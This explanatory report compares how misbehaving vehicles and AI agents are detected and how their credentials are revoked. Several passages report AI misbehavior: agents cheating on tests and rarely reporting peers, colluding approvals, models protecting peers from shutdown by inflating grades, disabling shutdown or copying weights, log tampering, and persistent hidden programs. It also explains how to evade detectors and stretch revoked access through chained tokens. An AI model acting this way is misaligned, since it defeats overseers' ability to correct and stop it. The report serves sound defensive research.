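The drawback of the short delay is that an honest car that spends more than 30 seconds in a tunnel without reception could lock itself when it comes out and would then need the authority to restore it. Allowing messages to be up to 15 minutes old would make this much rarer, but it would also raise the maximum delay to 30 minutes. Cars that have been parked for a long time would have to contact the authority before they could send messages again.

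The design also assumes that nobody can break into the chip. An attacker who extracted the keys could put any timestamp on messages and ignore the revocation order, so other cars would still need a lasting revocation list or certificates that expire.

Some chip-based schemes offer more privacy. *Direct Anonymous Attestation on the Road* describes how an authority can exclude a car without learning its long-term identity. But Scopelliti and colleagues warn that if the authority can't link a pseudonym to a particular vehicle, a revoked car might be able to enroll again.

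Faster revocation would do little about delays earlier in the process. If a witness stores its report until it gets home and the authority takes several days to investigate, it hardly matters whether the final step takes 20 seconds or an hour. 5GAA gives a week as an example of how long the full process might take. In the meantime, nearby cars would have to rely on temporary exclusion, as in LEAVE or Stinger.

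### Deciding whether to revoke

If a car sends false positions because its sensor is broken, a repair will solve the problem. 5GAA therefore treats revocation as one of several responses. The authority can choose not to act if other cars easily filter out the false messages or if the problem will soon end. It can also request a repair or a software update, stop issuing certificates to the car, or revoke some or all of the certificates the car already has.

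To help authorities choose, 5GAA suggests rating each case by its impact, how hard it is for other cars to detect, how widely it spreads, and how long it lasts. For example, a false message that causes unnecessary emergency braking and that only cars with advanced sensors can detect has low overall severity if it affects one intersection for a few days, but medium severity if it continues for weeks. These ratings are only suggestions. In 2024, 5GAA found that the V2X systems then being deployed had not specified when to use each response, and warned that this could lead to unfair outcomes.

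Mistaken revocations are hard to fix in the US design because a technician has to wipe the device and enroll it again in a secure environment. 5GAA suggests that some suspensions could instead end automatically after a set time or after a remote test.

Mistaken revocations would also fill the list. Brecht and colleagues assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, enough for about one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If authorities revoked 0.1% of the fleet, the list would have 300,000 entries and take about 12 MB. Cars with little storage would have to keep only the most important entries, such as those for nearby cars or for cars that misbehaved most seriously.

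An attacker might also break into the misbehavior authority and revoke the certificates of many honest cars. To limit the damage, the US design assigns each device to a particular series of revocation lists, so a compromised list generator can revoke only the devices assigned to it. Brecht and colleagues concluded that even mass revocation would not directly endanger lives, but they assumed that V2X only warns drivers and does not control the car.

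### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

The standards for reporting are now fairly mature. ETSI published interoperability tests in November 2023 and conformance tests in May 2024. The current version of TS 103 759 dates from January 2026. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format for systems that use SAE's V2X standards.

Having a standard does not mean cars have to use it. ETSI's 2026 text still cites the 2018 EU certificate policy, which left misbehavior reporting requirements to a later release. The standard also leaves each system to decide which observations to report and does not cover how a car should protect itself locally.

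USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, a Department of Transportation factsheet, says that several companies already supply certificates commercially for real deployments in the US. INTEGRITY Security Services (2020), a company that sells such a service, announced a test of the full process at a US highway research center with equipment from several manufacturers. Vehicle and roadside units detected misbehavior, reported it and received a list that revoked the device responsible. The announcement is some evidence that the parts can work together, but it does not show how often they would wrongly report a car that is behaving correctly.

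No public record appears to show that an authority revoked a car for sending false messages in ordinary traffic in 2025 or 2026.

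## Tracing a failure to an AI agent and revoking its access

A false beacon carries its sender's signature, so the authority only has to link that signature to a car. In a team of AI agents, the log usually shows who wrote each message, but working out which message caused the failure is hard. If the payment team's shop ends up running a malicious package, the researcher, planner, coder and reviewer all contributed.

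### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts searched the log of each failure for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

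The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When the model read a whole log at once, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by mapping which steps used the results of earlier ones. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent compared two rankings at step 16 but left out a film the table listed, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The map links the three steps, and checking the table against the comparison shows that the error began at step 16.

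When GLM-5.2, a newer model, read the whole log at once, it identified the responsible agent in 62.5% of the Who&When cases and the step in 17.9%. With DeFA, the same model identified the agent in 72.3% and the step in 52.7%, so most of the improvement in finding the step came from the method.

DeFA did even better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step. But *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers created these failures artificially, by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run if it then failed. This makes the right answer certain but can also make the error easy to recognize.

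*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the benchmark's agent systems. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time.

Models the researchers trained on that system's answers lost 31 to 99 percentage points when later steps also contained reasoning. General models without this training lost at most 9, so DeFA, which uses general models, probably doesn't depend much on this shortcut.

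Xu and Gao also tested GPT-4.1 on a benchmark that includes 55 failures agents had produced on their own, and it found the faulty step in 54.5% of them. That figure is probably a better guide to real use than 80%, although the sample is small.

Even human annotators agree less about long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.91 on runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs that averaged 120.

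These benchmarks identify only the earliest decisive error, so if a coder agent plants a backdoor and a colluding reviewer approves it, only the coder gets the blame. They were not designed to find saboteurs, and they don't establish motive. In the payment example, the researcher agent made the first mistake, but its model may be sound.

If an operator revoked an agent after every failure and was right 72.3% of the time, 28 of every 100 revocations would hit the wrong agent and leave the real culprit in place. It would be safer to wait for a pattern. If one agent caused three failures and the errors in assigning blame were independent, that agent would get the blame at least twice with a probability of

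0.723³ + 3 × 0.723² × 0.277 ≈ 81%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that their methods worked better on pooled results. In one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. But waiting for three failures makes sense only if each failure does limited damage.

### Whether agents report one another

A teammate may know about misconduct that is hard to find in a log. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents would report it. The researchers gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code.

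Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 90% to 97% of its final reports to the user, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. The other five models did so in 0% to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as the tests passed and never opened the message, so it had nothing to report. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat barely changed the reporting rate, which was 31% with the warning and 29% without it.

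The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when the fourth agent said nothing and 98% of the time when that agent confessed. A team may therefore get the fewest reports from the models that are most likely to join in. Reporting rates could also be lower in practice, since a saboteur is unlikely to announce what it has done.

Asking agents directly may work better than waiting for reports. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied GPT-6-Luna agents that had begun approving each other's work without the complete test log they were supposed to require. They did this in 50 of 60 later cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents whose memory the researchers had wiped. Yet when an auditor asked, none falsely claimed to have received the log. All 60 cases came from ten saved histories of one model, so other models may behave differently.

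Models sometimes protect a peer when they know that it faces shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* repeated experiments by Potter and colleagues in which one agent graded another agent's work, and a low grade would cause the other agent to be shut down. Some models inflated the grade. In other scenarios, they switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server.

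The replication confirmed that this happens more often when the two agents have worked well together, though some models' rates differed considerably from those in the original study. The four models tested with a human colleague who might be fired protected the human about as strongly as they protected an AI peer, so the behavior doesn't seem to come from a special loyalty among AIs.

This complicates revocation, because a rogue agent that has cooperated well for months may get the most protection. An operator could ask a reviewing agent only about the work, without mentioning what a bad grade would lead to, and have ordinary software revoke access.

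*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests copying the leniency programs that authorities use against cartels. The first colluding agent to hand over logs of the scheme would escape punishment, and agents that reported later would get less leniency. This could work on agents that respond to rewards, but a hijacked agent may not respond to them. Rewarding accusations also encourages false ones, so the operator would have to check the logs against its own records.

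### What a revoked credential refers to

An AI agent is much harder to identify than a car, which is a single physical object that its owner can't easily duplicate. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that someone can copy just an agent's weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation as well.

A credential could therefore refer to at least four things:

| The credential names | Revoking it stops | What can continue |
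|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Every agent that uses the model, including honest ones | The same task on a different model |
| The instructions and tools | Every agent with that exact setup | An agent with slightly different instructions |
| The running copy | One agent | A new copy with a new key |
| The operator | All of the operator's agents | The same people under another name |

What to revoke depends on the cause of the failure. If a web page has hijacked the research agent, revoking the running copy may be enough, as long as its replacement doesn't read the page or inherit the old copy's notes. If the model is misaligned, only withdrawing the model removes the cause. A malicious operator can restart an agent each time others revoke it.

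Revocation deters an attacker only if a new identity is slow or expensive to get. Suppose defenders take ten minutes to detect and revoke a malicious agent, and its operator needs ten seconds to start a new copy with a new key. The operator will have a working agent about 98% of the time. If the operator instead had to spend a day registering as a new company, it would have a working agent only 0.7% of the time.

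An agent may also arrange its own replacement. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the agent that created the unsanctioned message board was running out of computing budget. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it handed its work to a new agent with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others. Revoking the first agent's access after the handover would have achieved little.

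### How agents get credentials and pass on authority

Companies already issue credentials to ordinary programs, and many proposals for AI agents build on the same methods. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, works like this:

1. A program starts and asks a local identity service for a credential. It doesn't need a password.
2. The service asks the operating system or cloud platform which program is making the request, for example which user account and software package it runs under.
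3. If the answer matches an entry that an administrator has registered, the service issues a certificate with a name such as "shop/payments/coder". The certificate often lasts an hour or less.
4. The service renews the certificate automatically while the program runs.

This prevents an unknown program from posing as the coder. But 16 copies of the coder may all get the same name, and revoking it would stop them all. A prompt injection doesn't change the software, so a hijacked coder can still renew its certificate.

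Agents also need to prove on whose behalf they are acting. Under OAuth, a common standard for granting access, the planner can exchange its own token for one that the coder can use. The new token names the user and the coder, and can list the planner as an earlier participant. However, the standard for such exchanges (RFC 8693) requires receivers to base access decisions on the current participant, not earlier ones. The list helps trace a request afterward, but a receiver that follows the standard won't reject the coder's token just because someone has revoked the planner's access.

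Agentic JWT, a 2025 proposal, extends such tokens. It identifies an agent by a digital fingerprint of its instructions, tools and settings, and adds a signed chain that records who delegated the task. Changing even a comma in the instructions produces a new fingerprint, so a list of approved agents excludes any altered version. For the same reason, an attacker can evade a list of banned agents by making a trivial edit. The fingerprint doesn't change if the agent reads a poisoned web page after it starts, so it can't be used to detect that attack.

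A system can also limit how much authority an agent passes on. The basic rule is that

permissions of the child ⊆ permissions of the parent,

where the symbol ⊆ means that the child has nothing the parent lacks. If the planner can't issue refunds, no agent that it starts should be able to issue them.

*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that create other agents, lends each child part of its parent's computing budget and refuses to start a child if the parent doesn't have enough left. A child also gets access to work that its parent created after starting, which the parent's original list of permissions doesn't include. Comparing a child's permissions with those of the first agent in the tree therefore doesn't work, so *L3M* adds each generation's own work to the limit.

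### Children that outlive their parent's authority

Revoking a parent agent's access may leave its children running. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can create subagents. In the setup it describes, a child receives its parent's conversation history, most of the parent's tools and, as a fallback, the parent's login details.

Researchers told a main agent to open a certain file whenever a user wrote "popcorn". They then asked it to create a subagent that tells jokes about history. Their request didn't mention the file, but when a user wrote "popcorn" to the subagent, it opened the file and reported the contents. A malicious instruction could spread to subagents in the same way. Deleting it from the main agent's memory would not delete the copies that existing subagents have.

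The study didn't test what happens when an operator revokes the parent's credentials, but the result would probably depend on what the child holds:

- If the child uses the parent's own key, revoking that key stops both.
- If the child has its own token, the token works until it expires or someone revokes it separately.
- If the child has copied a password for an outside service, revoking the parent's identity has no effect on the password. Someone has to change it at the service.

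If each agent starts five others for four generations, the first agent and its descendants number 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781, and a revocation list could need an entry for each of them. The US vehicle system avoids a similar problem with its linkage seeds. A single entry could also cover a whole family of agents if each agent's credential listed all its ancestors and receivers rejected any credential with a revoked ancestor.

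Cai and colleagues propose a shared log in which a parent agent can revoke information it has already passed on. A child agent must check the log before using that information. They also propose a registry that fixes each child's permissions when it starts, so a later prompt injection can't expand them. However, the operator also can't reduce a running child's permissions and has to stop it instead.

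The power to stop agents needs limits too. In another of their tests, a subagent that reported bitcoin prices followed an instruction to terminate a second subagent that tracked those prices. An attacker could use the same method to remove an agent that monitors the team. Under the proposed registry, only an agent's direct parent could stop it without further approval.

Some products already restrict which agents can create subagents. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined one of them, the coding agent OpenCode. OpenCode's subagents can keep their parent's permission to edit files and run commands, but by default they can't create subagents of their own, so an operator has only one generation of subagents to find and stop.

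### Short-lived tokens

If an agent uses short-lived tokens, an operator can revoke its access by refusing to renew them, much as European authorities plan to refuse new certificates to a suspect car. The agent keeps its access until its current token expires, which takes up to five minutes if tokens last five minutes. A car with a week's supply of certificates can keep using them for up to a week.

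Agents can use much shorter-lived credentials than cars because they are usually online, whereas a car may be parked underground or out of range. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens would need 12,000 renewals an hour, or about three per second, which an ordinary server can handle. But an agent that acts every two seconds could take 150 actions before its token expires, and a single bank transfer could do serious harm. Before carrying out such an action, the receiver should check the agent's current status.

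Short token lifetimes may not cut off access if agents can delegate it. Suppose an operator stops renewing the planner's token, but the planner can still issue new five-minute tokens to other agents. Just before its own token expires, it issues one to the coder. The coder does the same for a tester, and the tester for a fourth agent. Together, the four tokens last up to 20 minutes, and the chain can continue indefinitely if agents can keep creating new agents.

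The remedy is to require a child's token to expire no later than its parent's, and to renew it only if the parent's is still valid. All the planner's descendants would then lose access within five minutes. However, a long job would also stop if an honest parent finished early or crashed, unless another agent or a person took over responsibility for the job.

### Agents of one operator

When a single company runs all the agents, it can stop a rogue agent's process. It can also send all tool calls through one gateway that checks each agent's status, so it doesn't need to distribute a revocation list to thousands of receivers. This avoids most of the difficulty vehicle networks have with revocation.

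The company can also tolerate more mistakes, because restarting an agent may take seconds, while a wrongly revoked car in the US system needs a technician. In the payment example, the company could pause all four agents while it investigates which one was at fault. An attribution method that is right 72% of the time would be a poor basis for a permanent ban, but it could help the company decide where to look first.

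Stopping the process doesn't stop everything the agent has started. In one test by Cai and colleagues, a subagent set up a disguised program to start whenever the user logged in, and it ran after a reboot. Stopping the subagent would not have removed the program. The company would also have to cancel scheduled jobs and replace any passwords the agent could have copied.

A single operator still needs to keep control of its own records and gateway. Greenblatt (2026) notes that some agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs. An agent that can change the list of valid credentials could restore its own access.

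### Agents of different operators

Suppose the shop's coder works with an agent that belongs to the payment provider. If the coder starts sending fraudulent requests, the provider can't stop the process, because it runs on the shop's computers. The provider can only reject the coder's credentials. Other companies that deal with the coder won't know about this unless someone tells them, so this case also has the problem of distributing revocation lists.

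Companies could instead check the credential with its issuer each time they receive a request. This is easier for agents than for cars because both sides are normally online. But it adds a delay, and the issuer learns which companies deal with each other. If the issuer's server is down, the company receiving the request has to either reject honest agents or risk accepting a revoked one.

BlockA2A, a 2025 proposal for agents from different organizations, uses a blockchain as a shared record of identities and actions, and programs on the blockchain to enforce access rules. The shared record could give every company the same information without making one of them the record keeper. It doesn't determine who may add an accusation or what evidence is enough. A signature proves that the coder sent a fraudulent request, but not whether the shop, an attacker or a faulty model was responsible.

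In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to AI agents. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a working group, WIMSE, on how programs in different systems identify themselves to one another. These efforts could make credentials compatible, but companies would still need a way to investigate reports and decide which agents to exclude, as the misbehavior authority does for vehicles.

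Yang and colleagues point out that an open system has to update trust and revocation as members join, leave or change roles. Until companies agree on how to do that, the payment provider's simplest option may be to suspend the whole shop. This would also block the shop's honest agents, but it would give the shop a strong reason to find the rogue one. The shop has the logs to identify it and can stop its process.

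## Detectors trained on examples of misbehavior

Tracing and revocation start after someone notices a problem. A system can detect problems with rules that people wrote, such as the speed check or Maris's message rules, or with a detector that learns from examples. To train such a detector, researchers label many messages or conversations as honest or malicious, and a learning algorithm adjusts the detector until its answers match the labels. The detector may learn patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it can fail on anything that looks different from its examples.

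### How a vehicle detector learns

Real V2X attacks are too rare to train detectors on, so researchers simulate them. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) expanded the original VeReMi dataset from five attacks to nearly 20, including false speeds, delayed messages and Sybil attacks, and added sensor errors. In these simulations, 30% of the vehicles are attackers, and all the traffic is within about 1.6 square kilometers of Luxembourg City.

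Researchers first choose the detector's inputs, or features. The simplest come straight from the beacon. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) uses time, pseudonym, position, speed, acceleration and heading. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes up to 22 features, some of which measure how well a beacon fits the sender's earlier ones and the reports of neighboring cars. A trained detector can thus use the results of plausibility and consistency checks as inputs.

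The simulator records what each car really did, so researchers can label a beacon by comparing its contents with that record. *VeReMi_Extension*, a labeled edition of the extended data, contains about 3.2 million messages, of which 59.5% are normal.

The 22-feature detector is a small neural network. Its first layer of 128 units computes weighted sums of the features, a second layer of 32 units combines the results, and the last layer produces one score for "honest" and one for "false". The detector chooses the label with the higher score. The network has about 7,100 parameters, which the learning algorithm adjusts step by step to reduce errors on the labeled examples.

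This gives a decision for each message. A receiver can combine several decisions to judge a sender, for example by flagging a car if at least five of its last ten beacons look false. If the detector wrongly flags 1.3% of honest beacons and its mistakes are independent, this rule wrongly flags an honest car about once in 10 million groups of ten beacons. In practice, mistakes come in runs, because a faulty sensor or a tall building affects many beacons in a row. That may be why larger groups only modestly reduced false alarms in CARdea's acceleration test.

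### Results on the extended VeReMi data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) compares two detectors on five of the attacks. Both examine a series of consecutive beacons. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, treats the series as one list of numbers. The other is a neural network with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning. It gains points for correct decisions and loses points for wrong ones, with a larger penalty for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm.

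The researchers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table lists F1 scores for complete data and for data with 20% of the values removed at random to imitate sensor failures and lost messages.

| Attack | Neural network, complete data | XGBoost, complete data | Neural network, 20% missing | XGBoost, 20% missing |
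|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Constant offset | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Scattered gaps reduced the network's performance the most. When the gaps followed a pattern, as they might if a building blocked certain signals, its F1 stayed at 0.80 or higher.

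The result for the constant offset is surprising, because the speed check cannot detect that attack. The network may have learned where the roads are, since in such a small area a shifted position will often land somewhere that no honest car in the training data drove. If it did, it would need new training for every city.

Like precision, F1 falls when attacks are rare. Roughly 40% of messages in the labeled data are false. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.98 at that rate would have an F1 of only about 0.01 if one message in 10,000 were false.

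### New roads and new attacks

If researchers randomly split the messages from one simulation into training and test data, the test data will include beacons that the same cars sent on the same streets, perhaps within a second of beacons in the training data. A detector can then score well by memorizing the streets. VeReMi Extension has no fixed split, so each research team has to make its own.

VeReMi NextGen avoids the problem by using separate areas of the German city of Ingolstadt for training and testing. This may be one reason its attacks are harder to detect, but Hermann and colleagues also changed the drivers, the types of road and the attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. *VehiGAN* proposes a detector that is harder to manipulate, and attributes the poor generalization of earlier detectors to changing V2X traffic and scarce, unbalanced training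 data.

Six of the attacks in VeReMi NextGen are new, including false reports of braking and reversed headings. A clean test of generalization would leave one type of attack out of the training data and then try the detector on it. A detector that had learned to recognize constant offsets might still catch a car that reports a mirror image of its position, since both attacks tend to put cars off the road. It might miss false braking, which changes other fields and can look like ordinary driving.

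The labels can also hide attacks. VeReMi NextGen counts a message as false only if at least one value differs from the truth by more than a set amount. This is reasonable, because nobody can tell a tiny lie from a sensor error. But a detector trained on these labels learns to accept small lies, and missing them doesn't lower its score.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Sedar and Kalalas also tested an attacker that knows the averages and typical spread of normal data but has no access to the detector. Anyone could estimate those figures by recording beacons. The attacker fills in missing values with numbers based on the normal averages and adjusts the ones that naturally vary most.

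This attack evaded the neural network 58% to 78% of the time. The network's overall accuracy was still 88% to 93%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. XGBoost was much harder to evade. The attack almost never succeeded against it under one pattern of missing values, but succeeded 35% of the time when 20% of the values were missing at random.

The results reversed when the attacker suppressed values in complete data. XGBoost's F1 dropped abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83, mainly because it flagged many honest messages, while the network's declined gradually from 1.00 to 0.93. Running both detectors might help, since an attacker would have to fool both at once. Both tests used only the random speed attack, and they assume the attacker can alter data on its way to the detector, which gives it more control than a car that can only choose the contents of its own beacons.

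An attacker can also interfere with training. In federated learning, many cars train a shared detector without handing over their raw data, so nobody can inspect all the examples. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* describes an attack that adds examples whose features mislead the detector but whose labels are correct, so checking the labels would not expose it.

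Detection scores also give every missed message the same weight. If a detector has 98% recall, the 2% of false beacons it misses might be the ones that cause emergency braking. Gaber and colleagues point out that earlier test frameworks mostly measured detection, not how vehicles moved in response.

### G-Safeguard: learning from who messages whom

A detector for AI agents has to turn free text into numbers to learn from it. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a message's meaning. It represents the team as a graph, with each agent as a point and each message as an arrow from sender to receiver. A graph neural network combines what each agent wrote with what it received, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. The network repeats this estimate after every round of discussion, so that the system can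 cut off suspected agents before the next round.

Wang and colleagues created the training data themselves. They gave teams of agents questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and told certain agents to spread wrong answers. They also planted false information in agents' memories and used an existing benchmark to build attacks on agents' tools. Because they had chosen the attackers, they knew which agents to label as attackers. All the agents in the training data ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

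After three rounds, the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly was lower with the detector than without it. On common-sense questions, the detector cut this share from 45.9% to 27.5% in a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents. In a star-shaped team of DeepSeek-V3 agents, where messages pass through a central agent, the share fell from 74.4% to 29.1%. Much of what remained probably didn't result from detector errors, since the share in the opening round was already 29.1% in the chain and 24.7% in the star.

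The detector also worked on much larger teams than the eight-agent ones used for this part of the training, reducing the share of misbehaving agents in a 65-agent team from 50.8% to 11.5%. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced attacks through their tools, the share was higher with the detector than without it in all four layouts. In a chain, it was 29.2% with the detector and 20.8% without. The system may have cut off honest agents that would otherwise have corrected the others.

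### BlindGuard: learning without labeled attacks

Outside a laboratory, nobody can supply thousands of labeled attackers. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore train a detector on normal conversations only and create artificial abnormal examples. They take the embedding **x** of an honest agent's message and move it in a random direction:

**x′** = **x** + *α*‖**x**‖**u**,

where ‖**x**‖ is the length of **x**, **u** is a random direction of length 1, and *α* sets the size of the move. A neural network then learns to group the normal examples closely and keep the altered ones apart. Its inputs are the agent's own message, its neighbors' messages and the average for the whole team.

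Once trained, the detector gives an agent a high suspicion score if it differs from the rest of its team. The method therefore depends, as a vote does, on most of the team being honest. It might also give a high score to an honest agent that was the only one to notice a mistake, or to a specialist whose work resembles nobody else's.

Miao and colleagues compared the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacker a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labeled examples of the attacks, reached 94% to 100%, while BlindGuard reached 60% to 94%.

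The order changed when they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memory. The table gives the AUC on common-sense questions.

| Team layout | G-Safeguard, known attack | G-Safeguard, new attack | BlindGuard, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 95% | 60% | 73% |
| Tree | 94% | 60% | 79% |
| Star | 96% | 64% | 76% |
| Random | 96% | 60% | 78% |

G-Safeguard lost most of its ability to tell attackers from honest agents when it was tested on a new attack. It had apparently learned to recognize a particular attack but learned little about what attacks have in common. BlindGuard did better but was still far from reliable.

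The tests were also easier than real use would be, because each team had exactly three compromised agents and the detectors flagged the three highest-scoring agents. Like SentinelNet, the detectors would therefore flag honest agents in a team with no attackers.

### AcMAS: reading a model's internal activations

Some attacks leave little trace in the text. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked whether hertz measure pitch. The attacker supplies a plausible passage saying that pitch depends on many things besides frequency, which nudges the agent toward the wrong answer. The researchers' system, AcMAS, examines the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text.

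AcMAS records the activations in the model's final layer at the end of each response. It averages them over about 100 normal runs to get a prototype *μ* of normal behavior. For an agent with activations *h*, it then calculates

*δ* = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*),

where cos(*h*, *μ*) is close to 1 if the two point in nearly the same direction. AcMAS flags the agent if *δ* exceeds 0.12. The prototype needs no examples of attacks, but Xu and colleagues used labeled attacks to choose the threshold.

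Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on five sets of attacks, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. In synchronous teams, where agents respond in fixed rounds, AcMAS averaged an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.22 above G-Safeguard, the better of the two graph-based detectors designed for AI teams. The other, BlindGuard, averaged 0.56. In asynchronous teams, where each agent works whenever it has a task, AcMAS reached 0.93. The graph-based detectors did much worse there because they rely on messages arriving in rounds. The paper gives the gap between AcMAS and G-Safeguard in asynchronous teams as 0.55, but its detailed results for G-Safeguard average 0.43, which makes the gap 0.50.

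Part of the gap may come from the threshold each detector used to separate malicious agents from honest ones. In the synchronous tests, G-Safeguard had an AUC of 91% to 94%, so it usually ranked attackers as more suspicious than honest agents. A better threshold might have raised its F1.

AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents, which is a high rate for a check that runs on every response. At 5%, a team of four honest agents that each respond ten times has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

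False alarms can become far more common when the task changes. When Xu and colleagues built AcMAS's prototype from agents answering common-sense questions and then used it on agents working with tools, it flagged every honest agent. After they added 200 normal runs of the new task, it flagged 16% of honest agents, and with 300 it flagged 7%. They say that building a new prototype would take only 50 to 100 runs, but someone would have to notice that the task had changed and supply runs known to be free of attacks.

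Flagging every agent still produced an F1 of 0.49, because about a third of the agents in that test were attackers. If the asynchronous teams had the same share of attackers, flagging every agent there would have beaten G-Safeguard's average.

An attacker might also change the prototype gradually. In synchronous teams, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round, keeping 70% of the old one and taking 30% from agents it has just classified as normal. After ten rounds, the original prototype has a weight of less than 3%. An attacker that stays just below the threshold could pull the prototype toward its own behavior, much as a car can shift its reported position a little each second without failing the speed check. A single attacker among eight agents could contribute at most about an eighth of the prototype if AcMAS classified the other seven as normal, but a group of attackers could contribute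 more.

Xu and colleagues leave such attacks for future work. They suggest updating the prototype only from agents judged normal, but their update formula already does this, and the restriction would not exclude an attacker that stays below the threshold.

AcMAS can also miss misalignment. If a model tends to cut corners in its ordinary work, the normal runs will contain that behavior, and the prototype will represent it as normal.

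### What each detector needs to access

| | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Conversations with labeled attackers | Normal conversations | Normal runs, and labeled attacks to set the threshold |
| Data it reads | All messages, with senders and receivers | All messages, with senders and receivers | Each agent's internal activations |
| Who could run it | Whoever controls the team's communication | Whoever controls the team's communication | Whoever runs the model |

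A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the model's activations, which adds only about 0.2% to the running time. With a commercial model, usually only the provider could run such a detector, and the customer would have to trust the result. Xu and colleagues argue that companies often handle their most sensitive tasks with local models, where AcMAS would work.

Access is even harder to get between companies. In the payment example, the payment provider receives messages from the shop's coder but cannot see the coder's activations or the messages inside the shop's team, so it could not use any of these detectors without the shop's cooperation.

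### Attacks that the researchers wrote themselves

Researchers test both vehicle and AI detectors on attacks they wrote or chose themselves. A high score shows that the detector recognizes those attacks, which may have little in common with what a real attacker would do.

The AI examples are often crude. Xu and colleagues describe a memory attack that plants the claim that Groundhog Day falls on March 15 in an alternate universe. The attacking agent is also instructed to convince the others. A detector could learn to recognize odd phrasing or a pushy tone, which a careful attacker would avoid. The hidden instruction in the payment example would look like an ordinary setup step.

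Vehicle researchers can list the fields that an attacker could falsify. A false beacon has to change one of a small set of numbers by enough to affect how another car drives. The list helps researchers search for gaps in their examples, although attacks that falsify several fields by small amounts can still be hard to find. There is no comparable list for AI agents, because an agent can mislead others with any wording or by leaving out a relevant fact.

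Publishing a detector also lets attackers test their attacks against it. Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks, and an attacker tries different versions of an attack on its own copy. If the results are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding a version that gets through within 20 attempts, and a 99% chance within 100. It can then use that version against everyone who has the same detector. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, but would also prevent outside researchers from testing it.

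Tests would be more informative if one team built the detector and another wrote the attacks, revising them after each failure. AI developers can easily repeat such tests, and vehicle researchers can run them in simulation.

### What "attack success rate" measures

Results for AI teams are hard to compare even when the attacks have the same name. In their review of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that mainly evaluate how secure such systems are. Thirteen of these works calculated their own attack success rates, but counted different events and used different conditions for success.

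Suppose an attacker misleads one of a team's eight agents in each of ten test runs, but the team still gives the right final answer every time. The attack success rate is 12.5% if it means the share of agents misled, 100% if it means the share of runs in which any agent was misled, and 0% if it means the share of final answers that were wrong.

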